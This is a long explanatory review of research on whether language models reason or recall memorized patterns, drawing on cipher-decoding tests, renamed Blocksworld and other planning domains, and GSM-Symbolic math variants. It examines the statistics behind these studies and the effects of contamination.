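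Knowledge of English could also explain the decoding results. Most strings of letters are not words, so a decoded phrase with one wrong letter usually has an obvious correction. Suppose a model decodes each letter correctly 95% of the time. It will get all 12 letters of a phrase right 54% of the time (0.95^12). If it can also correct any single error, its accuracy rises to 88%. It can't correct invented words this way, so it would score 34 points lower on them even if it had stored no coded words.

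A score on random strings therefore understates how well a model would decode the messages people normally send. It better indicates how reliably the model applies the rule and how it would handle a password or an unfamiliar name. In such cases, the same knowledge of English can cause errors. For example, GPT-4o correctly decoded every letter of "rakibo zlmqwe" in its steps, but then gave the answer as "ranker zlmqwe".

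The table also shows little sign of a frequency effect when the decoded words were invented. GPT-4o got 7 of 25 right at the common shift 3, compared with 10 and 8 at the other shifts. With so few items, these differences could easily be chance, but they don't support the claim that GPT-4o was better at shift 3 regardless of the text.

Reasoning models sometimes treated correctly decoded text as suspect because it was nonsense. Alibaba's QwQ-32B did this repeatedly when its decoded strings were not English, and it often reached the limit of 1,024 tokens without answering. Its score of zero on decoding invented words is therefore weak evidence that it could not apply the rule. GPT-4o could write a program for the cipher, and every program that Musawi and Lu ran gave correct output at every shift, even when the model's own answer was wrong. They suspect that GPT-4o had memorized the code, but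 a memorized program still works on new messages, so a model that can run code has a general method available.

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, found similar guessing in longer texts, such as invented medical and financial records. Models had to infer the cipher from three examples. They often made errors in names and often replaced words with synonyms, which letter-by-letter decoding would not produce. Li and colleagues then added noise to the 40 most predictable texts before enciphering them. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 25.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 24.3% to 5.8% for o1-mini.

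### Whether the gaps have closed

On probable words, the effect of task frequency has nearly disappeared in at least one reasoning model. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on 25 of the most probable words from Prabhakar and colleagues' test at each of the 25 shifts. With a simple prompt for step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting decoded 98.4% of the words, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for Llama 3.1 405B. o3-mini made only 10 errors in 625 words, so even if all of them fell on the 22 less common shifts, its average there was at least 98%. With another prompt, its score fell to 24.6%, largely because its answers were in the wrong format.

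Results on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet so that A becomes Z, support the same conclusion. Atbash is rarer than shift ciphers, and in CipherBank the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 3.1% on it, against 38.2% on rot-13. The full o1 model scored higher on Atbash (79.0%) than on rot-13 (59.9%). *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) likewise reports that the reasoning model o4-mini far outperformed GPT-4o on Atbash. Enciphered text took about 2.4 to 2.5 times as many tokens as the original in both Atbash and the shift cipher, so token count is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o did worse on Atbash.

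All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and no published study appears to compare shifts 13 and 12 on the leading models of late 2026. Invent with Python (2026) sent chat models from OpenAI and DeepSeek a message in rot-13 without naming the cipher, and both decoded it, but one message at a common shift cannot show whether rarer shifts are harder. Given o3-mini's results, the strongest current models probably decode short, ordinary messages about equally well at any shift. It is less clear whether they still do worse on improbable answers, because that effect was large in o1 and Chen and colleagues tested only probable words.

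Small models still favor some shifts over others. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random letters as ciphertext and asked which shift had produced them. An unbiased model would assign the same probability to all 26 shifts, including zero, because random letters contain no evidence for any of them. Instead, the probabilities were uneven, and the pattern differed from model to model. These biases alone do not show that a model would decode a real message wrongly, because the message contains evidence that could outweigh them.

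## Planning problems with every name replaced

Decoding a cipher means applying one rule to each letter in turn. In a planning problem, a model has several rules and must work out which to apply and in what order. A tester can replace every name in the problem without changing the rules, so the solution keeps the same steps.

### Three blocks in disguise

In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose a green block sits on a red one, a blue block stands beside them, and the goal is to have red on blue. The hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, so it has to move the green block first. The table shows the shortest plan with its original names, then with the English words used in a well-known renamed version of the problem, and then with random strings.

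| Step | Original names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack green red | feast green red | wq7t h8m c3y |
| 2 | put-down green | succumb green | n4ke h8m |
| 3 | pick-up red | attack red | r9xb c3y |
| 4 | stack red blue | overcome red blue | j2ud c3y v5z |

The rules change in the same way. Under the original names, the hand can pick up a block if the block is clear, the block is on the table, and the hand is empty. With the new names, one can attack an object if "province", "planet" and "harmony" are all true. The prompt still states every rule, so the problem remains solvable.

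A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the start to the goal. It uses names only to check whether two things are the same, so renaming doesn't affect it. If renaming changes a language model's success rate, the cause must be how the model reads or uses the names. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems into the 1998 International Planning Competition for a similar reason, to check that the competing planners did not depend on a particular domain (a set of actions and rules, such as Blocksworld).

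### Mystery Blocksworld

The version with misleading words, known as Mystery Blocksworld, is part of the planning benchmark *PlanBench* (2022). In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The table shows how many it solved.

| Prompt | Original names | Misleading words | Random strings |
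|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and problem only | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| With one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| With one example that explains each step | 214 | 54 | not tested |

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any success with the original names probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change". They then tested whether feedback helped, using 50 problems of each kind that GPT-4 had failed. A plan-checking program pointed out GPT-4's errors for up to 15 rounds. With this feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of the problems with the original names but only 5 of those with misleading words.

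These results show that GPT-4 depended heavily on the names, but they don't show what it used them for. It might have been recalling typical plans, or using a weak planning procedure that failed when the rules were hard to read. People solved 39 of 50 problems with the original names, but the study did not test people on the disguised ones, so it is unclear how much harder the disguise makes the problems for someone who does reason.

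A model trained specifically to write plans provides more direct evidence of memorization. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that the model solved none of the renamed Blocksworld problems and went back to writing actions from the original domain, which did not appear in the renamed problems. Misreading the new names would not explain why it produced the old ones.

### Eight domains and 360 new tasks

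The 2023 findings no longer hold for the strongest models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026). The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some required plans of over 1,000 steps. In the other domains, the solver must push boxes around a grid (Sokoban), paint floor tiles with robots (Floortile), deliver packages (Transport), run an elevator (Miconic), coordinate planetary rovers (Rovers), make sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack), or collect spanners and tighten nuts (Spanner).

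Each model received the rules and the task in a formal planning language, along with solved examples from two other domains. It had one attempt and could not use tools. A validation program simulated each plan and rejected any that broke a rule or missed the goal. In a second version of every task, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and properties.

| Solver | Original names | Random strings | Share of score kept |
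|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 100% |

When random strings replaced every name, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, which had 30 minutes per task. The tasks were new, so the model could not have memorized their plans, and it had no familiar names to rely on. This is strong evidence that the model learned an algorithm, at least for these eight domains.

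All six models did worse overall after renaming, so names still helped. Small differences within a domain mean little because each model tried each task only once. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 Spanner tasks with the original names and 41 with random strings, though there is no obvious reason random strings would make those tasks easier.

Long plans also require a model to copy the strings very accurately. A plan of 200 steps with three names per step contains 600 names, and a single wrong one usually makes the plan invalid. A model that miscopied one name in 1,000 would spoil about 45% of such plans (1 − 0.999^600) even if its planning were perfect. Copying errors could therefore account for some of the weaker models' losses.

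### Recognizing a problem from its structure

Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that the model consistently identified four of the domains from their rules alone but never identified the other four. In Sokoban, which it did identify, it inferred that the strings described an agent pushing things around a grid.

If the model scored well because it recognized the domains, it should have lost many more tasks in the four it did not recognize. It lost 4 tasks in Childsnack and 1 each in Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. The table totals the results for each group and includes two other models, but Corrêa and colleagues checked only Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning for signs of recognition.

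| Domains | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized by Gemini 3.1 Pro: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | 104 → 97 | 73 → 43 | 50 → 12 |
| Not recognized: Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 141 → 134 | 132 → 109 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in each group, so recognition probably doesn't explain why it did so well on renamed tasks. But a model can recognize a domain without writing that down. The second group also contains Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, and language models do especially well in such domains. The losses are also net figures, and the first group's includes a loss of seven tasks in Floortile and a gain of four in Transport.

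A model that recognizes Blocksworld still has to work out a plan, because it has no stored one for a new arrangement of hundreds of blocks. It can remember a general strategy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the familiar one of putting every block on the table and building the goal from there. That strategy works for any number of blocks, so it is a learned algorithm even if the model first learned it from a textbook. Recognition does undermine the claim that the model planned from the stated rules alone. Because all eight domains are public, a test of planning in an unfamiliar domain would need new rules as well as new names.

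The other two models lost a much larger share in the first group, 41% against 17% for GPT-5 and 76% against 24% for DeepSeek-R1. Perhaps the models need the familiar names in those domains to recall useful knowledge. But the first group was also harder for both models to begin with, and any extra difficulty may reduce performance more on harder tasks.

Renamed problems can become familiar to models once they are published. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B 300 four-block problems, each under 15 different sets of names. When the names were random strings, the model explicitly recognized Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the usual actions. It did not do this with the other 14 sets. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the model's training data.

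### Renaming a few names at a time

Another study seems to contradict the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the action and property names in 40 small Blocksworld problems with labels such as "act3" and "pred7".

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
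| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0% to 79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0% to 75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3% to 55.4% |

The model never declined to answer. It failed because it wrote more actions that were malformed or that the rules did not allow at that point. The problems were the same at every level, so Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the names.

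The study is recent, but it tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in 2024 and did not train to reason at length. Qwen could write at most 2,048 tokens per problem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 30 times as many. Qwen's results fit those of other models not trained to reason at length. GPT-4.1, one such model, solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' renamed tasks. On the easier four-block problems, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that its score fell from 92% with the original names to 18% with misleading words.

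The token limit alone probably doesn't explain the low scores. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' test with misleading words, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a smaller model of the same family, stopped on its own after about 1,500 tokens per problem, well short of 2,048, and solved none of the problems. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba did train to reason, averaged about 16,000 tokens on the same problems and solved 35%.

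The size of the drop is also uncertain. With 40 problems, the fall from 67.5% to 40% is a difference of 11 problems. In another test in the same study, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of problems with the original names and 35% of renamed ones. The two sets were generated separately, which weakens the comparison, but the result shows how much the choice of problems matters. The prompt that Debnath and colleagues print for fully renamed problems also still contains the comment "Blocks planning domain", which could have revealed the original domain to the model.

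### Misleading words and random strings

Replacement names can be ordinary words or random strings, and the two interfere with a model in different ways, though many studies treat "renamed" as a single condition. A word such as "attack" has associations that conflict with its role in the problem. A random string has few associations, but it breaks into several tokens and is harder to track and copy.

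*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of names on Blocksworld. A model proposes a plan, a checker reports the first action that fails and the condition it violated, and the system asks the model for a correction. The token counts are averages per problem, including problems the model never solved.

| Model | Measure | Original names | Random strings | Misleading words |
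|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Solved | 99.7% | 78.7% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Tokens | 2,734 | 4,561 | 16,900 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Solved | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Tokens | 2,565 | 3,011 | 3,631 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Solved | 100% | 100% | 100% |

gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had no failures with random strings but failed nearly a quarter of the problems with misleading words. A tester who used only misleading words might have wrongly concluded that the model can't plan without familiar names. For Qwen3-32B, the difference in success is too small to interpret, since two runs on 100 of the misleading problems gave 82% and 74%. But it used nearly four times as many tokens with misleading words as with random strings. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model from Google, solved every problem, so small Blocksworld problems may soon be too easy to reveal any difference,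 at least when the model gets feedback.

Accuracy also depends heavily on which words the tester chooses. QwQ-32B's accuracy on the same 300 problems ranged from 5% to 47% across Kharlapenko and colleagues' sets of names. It did worst when the words formed a coherent story of their own, such as a legal proceeding or a gardening cycle, or suggested actions that undo each other, such as "open" and "close". Unrelated words lowered accuracy less. A single score for "renamed Blocksworld" therefore reflects the chosen words as much as the model.

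Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for the words that most harm planning. They had a small language model suggest deceptive names, then trained it with reinforcement learning to produce names that made another model's plans fail. These are the success rates on Blocksworld, without feedback.

| Names | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
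|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 92% |
| Random English words | 56% | 44% |
| Deceptive words suggested by a model | 55% | 72% |
| Words optimized to cause failure | 33% | 40% |

Random English words are not neutral, and o4-mini did worse with them than with words a model had chosen to deceive it. Both models did even worse with the optimized words, which also hurt the performance of models that the training had not targeted. Results with the optimized words show how badly a model can do with the worst names this search found, but they are a poor guide to performance on an ordinary problem with unfamiliar terms, such as a company's internal codes.

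Random strings can also affect performance. *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of how AI agents discover tools, compared three kinds of labels in 40 episodes each with Anthropic's Claude Opus. Pronounceable nonsense such as "varmkey" led the model to invent a fantasy game around the words. With random eight-character strings, it lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that did not exist. Single letters worked best, since they carry little meaning and are easy to copy. Corrêa and colleagues used random strings, so their test may somewhat understate how well the models plan without meaningful names.

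### What the extra reasoning is for

Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on renamed tasks, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536. One explanation is that the model plans as usual but needs extra tokens to work out what each action does and to write out longer names. The other is that it plans less well without familiar names and makes up for it with trial and error. If the first explanation is right, a model with enough tokens should succeed as often on renamed tasks as on the original ones.

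This happened with gpt-oss-120b when the new names were random strings. It solved every problem under both sets of names and used 17% more tokens with the random ones, a small enough increase that reading and copying the names could explain it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to this pattern, keeping 94% of its score. It may have run out of tokens on some of the tasks it no longer solved, but Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many. McCoy and colleagues saw something similar in o1, which reasoned for longer on a rare cipher but often decoded it just as accurately.

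By contrast, QwQ-32B's reasoning grew from about 3,600 to 16,200 tokens with the standard misleading words, while its accuracy fell from 96% to 35%. Kharlapenko and colleagues examined the model's internal vectors for each action and found that they initially depended on the word used for the action. As the model reasoned, the vectors for the same action under different names became more alike, until the similarity levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. At about that point, the model usually stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans.

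To test whether these changes mattered, they took vectors from late in the model's reasoning and inserted them near the beginning of its reasoning on other problems. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%, so part of the extra reasoning goes into learning what the names mean, and this learning helps. But after the vectors had settled, the model used about 9,000 more tokens on average, more than twice what it needed for a whole problem with the original names. Learning the names at the start can't account for those tokens, so the planning itself had probably become less efficient.

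To separate interpretation from planning more directly, Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the optimized names back into sensible ones, then gave it the problem in its own translation. On a simple task of walking to an object in a grid, it recovered most of the meanings and planned with a high success rate, even for names that had previously made it fail. In Blocksworld, the translations were somewhat less accurate but still mostly right. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore translate the names and solve the problem in separate steps, but it often failed when it had to do both at once.

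This result rules out misunderstanding of the renamed rules as the reason the model failed. It does not show that the model plans independently of names, because the translation also restored the familiar words, and with them whatever the model had memorized about those words. Translating the misleading words into single letters instead would remove the conflicting associations without restoring the helpful ones.

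## Grade-school math problems with new names and numbers

Renaming a planning problem leaves its solution unchanged. In a math word problem, a tester can also change the numbers, so that the same steps lead to a different answer and a memorized answer is wrong. Researchers also use problems with changed numbers to detect contamination. The best-known test of this type starts from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems that OpenAI published in 2021 and that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. GSM8K is so widely used that its 1,319 test problems, or close copies of them, could easily be in a model's training text.

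### From one problem to fifty

In one GSM8K problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls the tube held. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned this problem and 99 others from the test set into templates. The table shows the template and three versions of the problem. The Valeria version comes from the test, and the Nadia version is an invented example.

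| Version | Name | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | any name | x | y | z | t | t − x − y − z |
| Original | Sophie | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Variant | Valeria | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |
| Variant | Nadia | 26 | 64 | 15 | 193 | 88 |

Each template also sets conditions on the numbers, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. A program generated 50 variants of each template, which gave 50 test sets of 100 problems each. The researchers, most of them at Apple, read ten variants of every template and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models solved. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

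### The 2024 results

The last column of the table comes from a further test, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each problem a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | 100 originals | Variants | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
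| Gemma2-27b-it | 92% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the originals, though GPT-4o's score differed by only 0.1 points. Changing only the names had little effect on average. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, and adding the irrelevant clauses lowered them far more. The paper reports a loss of up to 65%, meaning percentage points, with Phi-3-mini falling from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set to 18.0% with the added clauses.

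Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred from these results that the models do not really reason. The argument runs as follows:

1. A variant takes the same reasoning steps as its original, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both.
2. Most models did worse on the variants, and each model's score differed from one set of 100 to another.
3. When the researchers added relevant clauses, accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew.
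4. Models turned irrelevant clauses into calculations.
5. The best explanation is that models match a problem to similar ones from training and reproduce those steps, instead of reasoning formally.

The evidence from longer problems is mixed. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one extra clause and 44.8% with two, but o1-preview rose from 92.7% to 95.4% with one and scored 94.0% with two. A model that reasons but sometimes makes mistakes would also do worse on longer problems, since each step is another chance to go wrong.

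Some of the published scores also look like copying errors. In five cases, a base model and its instruction-trained version have the same average and standard deviation on the variants, which is very unlikely for two different models. One of these models, Gemma-7b, has the largest drop of all, from 50% to 25.6%. When other researchers reran it in 2026, it scored 48.0% and 47.7%.

### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 problems

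Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any problem of this type. On 100 such problems, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points, so a score from about 84% to 96% would be unsurprising. The drop for Gemma2-27b-it, from 92% to 88.3%, is little more than one standard error.

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original problems as exact and tested whether the 50 scores on the variants differed significantly from it. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that the score on the originals is uncertain too. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant if that uncertainty were included, but they think extensive statistical testing would add little to the paper's main point.

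The differences between the 50 sets are also no larger than chance would produce. For Gemma2-9b, the standard deviation was 3.0 points, while independent sets of 100 problems would give 4.1 points for a model with the same average accuracy. The variation does show that the model isn't a perfect solver, because a perfect solver would get every version right.

Generating more variants of the same 100 problems does not solve this. All versions of the toy problem have the same wording and solution, so a model that misunderstands one will probably misunderstand the rest. In the 2026 rerun, gemma-2-27b-it got every version right or every version wrong for 56 of the 100 problems. At 90% accuracy, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points if all 5,000 answers were independent, but still 3 points if the model always got all versions of a problem right or all of them wrong.

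That rerun is Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They tested 20 of the 25 models, all of them open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and analyzed the answers with a mixed-effects model. This statistical method gives each of the 100 problems its own level of difficulty, estimated from all of its versions, and then estimates how much a new version changes the chance of success on the same problem. In symbols,

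log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + difficulty of this problem + effect of being a variant.

Długosz and colleagues measured the uncertainty by refitting the model 2,000 times, each time on 100 problems drawn at random with repeats allowed. They kept each problem together with all 50 of its variants, so the variants never counted as separate pieces of evidence.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. Twenty tests at the usual 5% level should produce about one false positive, and when Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, only phi-2's drop, from 60% to 39.7%, remained significant.

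The other models may also have had a drop. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. A test of 100 problems is too small to reliably detect a drop of that size in a single model. But the 19 drops are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same problems. If the originals happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would do worse on the variants.

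### Larger numbers in the variants

The variants might be harder partly because their numbers are larger. In the toy problem, Sophie's numbers are 31, 8, 9 and 62, while Valeria's are 71, 47, 30 and 238. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of problems and found that the variants' numbers were systematically larger. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers at or below a given cutoff differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points, depending on the cutoff.

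Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this possibility. They found somewhat more three-digit answers among the variants but judged that the range had not increased significantly. They also gave two models, Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium, plain addition problems and found them nearly perfect up to four digits. That check was sound for those two models, since in the rerun Gemma2-9B was not sensitive to the size of the numbers and Phi-3-medium had no significant drop. But weaker models can struggle with numbers that these two handle easily.

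Długosz and colleagues summed the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, which gives 5.1 for the Sophie problem and 7.4 for the Valeria problem, and added this sum to the statistical model. The table shows the eight language models with significant drops. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer are half as high on a variant, which would reduce a 60% chance to 43%.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number size | Still significant? |
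|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

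Allowing for number size removed the significance of the drop in four of the eight cases. Of these four, number size accounts for about half of the effect on the log-odds scale in Phi-3.5-mini, but only about a fifth in gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it. The drops in the two Gemma models lost significance mainly because they were already close to the threshold.

### What other prompts revealed

To find out why these eight models did worse, Długosz and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in four ways. One version reworded the solutions, and another divided them into the given facts, the quantity to find and the calculation. The other two, one plain and one structured, required the model to write a short Python program, which a computer ran. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the new prompts.

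Phi-2 still had a significant drop with both prompts in ordinary language, but not with either code prompt. With the plain code prompt, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, so its score on the variants was 27 points higher than with the original prompt. It could evidently set up many of these problems without being able to do the arithmetic. (Some of its failures with the original prompt were blank answers, which a change of format could also have fixed.)

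Gemma-2b's drop persisted when the solutions were only reworded but disappeared when they listed the given facts, which suggests that the model had trouble tracking what each number referred to. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data. With the reworded solutions, Llama-3-8B often returned nothing and solved only 21% of the original problems, so its lack of a significant drop there is hard to interpret.

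These diagnoses are tentative, as Długosz and colleagues acknowledge. Eight models and four prompts make 32 tests, and a drop can lose statistical significance without shrinking much. Gemma-2-9b's drop was 7.9 points with the original prompt and 5.5 with the reworded one.

### Whether an arithmetic slip is a reasoning failure

Długosz and colleagues think that an arithmetic error is not a failure of reasoning. They define mathematical reasoning as constructing a logically consistent way to solve the problem, which phi-2 could often do even when it got the arithmetic wrong. On this view, the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic made it partly a test of calculation, so its results exaggerate how badly the models reason.

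There is also a good case for counting the arithmetic slip as an error. Someone who asks a model for a total needs the right one. Addition is also a procedure that should work for numbers of any size, so a model that adds small numbers correctly and larger ones wrongly has not fully learned it. Larger numbers may also harm the reasoning itself, as they often did in a 2025 study by Shrestha, Kim and Ross that Długosz and colleagues cite, so handing the arithmetic to a computer might not be enough.

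An arithmetic slip is poor evidence that a model cannot reason, but it is good evidence against the claim that the model has a general procedure for solving word problems. Arithmetic and reasoning errors can also occur together. In the problem about Valeria's toys, Mistral-7B-Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158 instead of the other way around, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. A grader who checks only the final answer can't tell that only the first mistake was arithmetic.

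### Twins written by people

Templates can reveal memorized answers but not memorized solution methods, and better statistics cannot fix this limitation. A model that has memorized the steps for the toy problem (add the three numbers and subtract the sum from the total) will solve all 50 variants, even if it has not learned to solve word problems in general.

Detecting those requires new problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The writers saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that many steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the answers differed. They also removed problems until the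 sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which avoids much of the number-size problem in GSM-Symbolic.

They checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

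Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, and nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it. With more than 1,200 problems in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points for a model that scores near 85%, so chance alone is unlikely to produce an 8-point drop. The leading models of the time had almost no drop.

Phi-2 lost only 6 points on GSM1k, compared with 20 in the rerun of GSM-Symbolic. The prompts and problems differed, but the smaller drop is consistent with larger numbers causing much of its trouble with the GSM-Symbolic variants. Phi-2 also solved over half of the GSM1k problems, which it could not have memorized. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with inflated GSM8K scores can still reason, but less well than those scores suggest.

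They also looked for the cause of the inflated scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop assigned the text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, had almost no drop. Developers may also have raised GSM8K scores indirectly, by training on similar problems or by choosing the model version that scored best on it.

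An easier way to change the solution is to reverse the problem, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *REVERSEMATH*. A reversed toy problem would give the number of balls and ask for the number of blocks. Models often failed reversed problems even when they had solved the GSM-Symbolic version, but the effect varied by model. On reversed GSM8K problems, Llama3.1-8B fell from 52.1% to 41.4%, while Gemma3-27B rose from 95.0% to 96.1%. Models gave the original problem's answer only 1.4% of the time, and some of those matches could be coincidences. Repeating a memorized answer can therefore explain few of the failures, but following a memorized solution could explain more.

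### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The statistical objections to GSM-Symbolic hardly affect its results on problems with irrelevant clauses added, because accuracy fell by 15 to 60 points, which is far too much to be chance. Długosz and colleagues did not rerun that test. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

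Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many problems in which such a remark called for subtraction. If so, the models relied on a memorized statistic about how word problems usually work, not on a stored answer. Putting eight solved variants of the same problem in the prompt did not help most of the models tested, though it helped some weaker ones considerably. It is less clear that the errors show an inability to reason, because nearly every number in an ordinary word problem matters and a student might make the same mistake. The paper compares the models with grade-school students but reports no students' scores.

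GSM-Symbolic is still commonly cited, as *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) notes, but the models it tested are now over two years old. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested one of them, GPT-4o mini, and three newer models on the same 100 problems. The study kept the original numbers and made seven other kinds of change, each at up to five levels of severity, for 4,473 tests in total. The scores below give more weight to tests in which more of the text changed. On unanswerable questions, a model scored well if it recognized that they couldn't be answered.

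| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Spelling errors and other noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| New formatting | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Unneeded detail | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |
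| Unanswerable question | 70% | 66% | 71% | 77% |

Irrelevant sentences seriously hurt the performance of only GPT-4o mini. This was not a direct retest of the kiwi problem, because Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote their clauses to look relevant, while Golsefid used sentences that a language model had judged irrelevant. Still, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash performed well under every change that altered neither the question nor the instructions.

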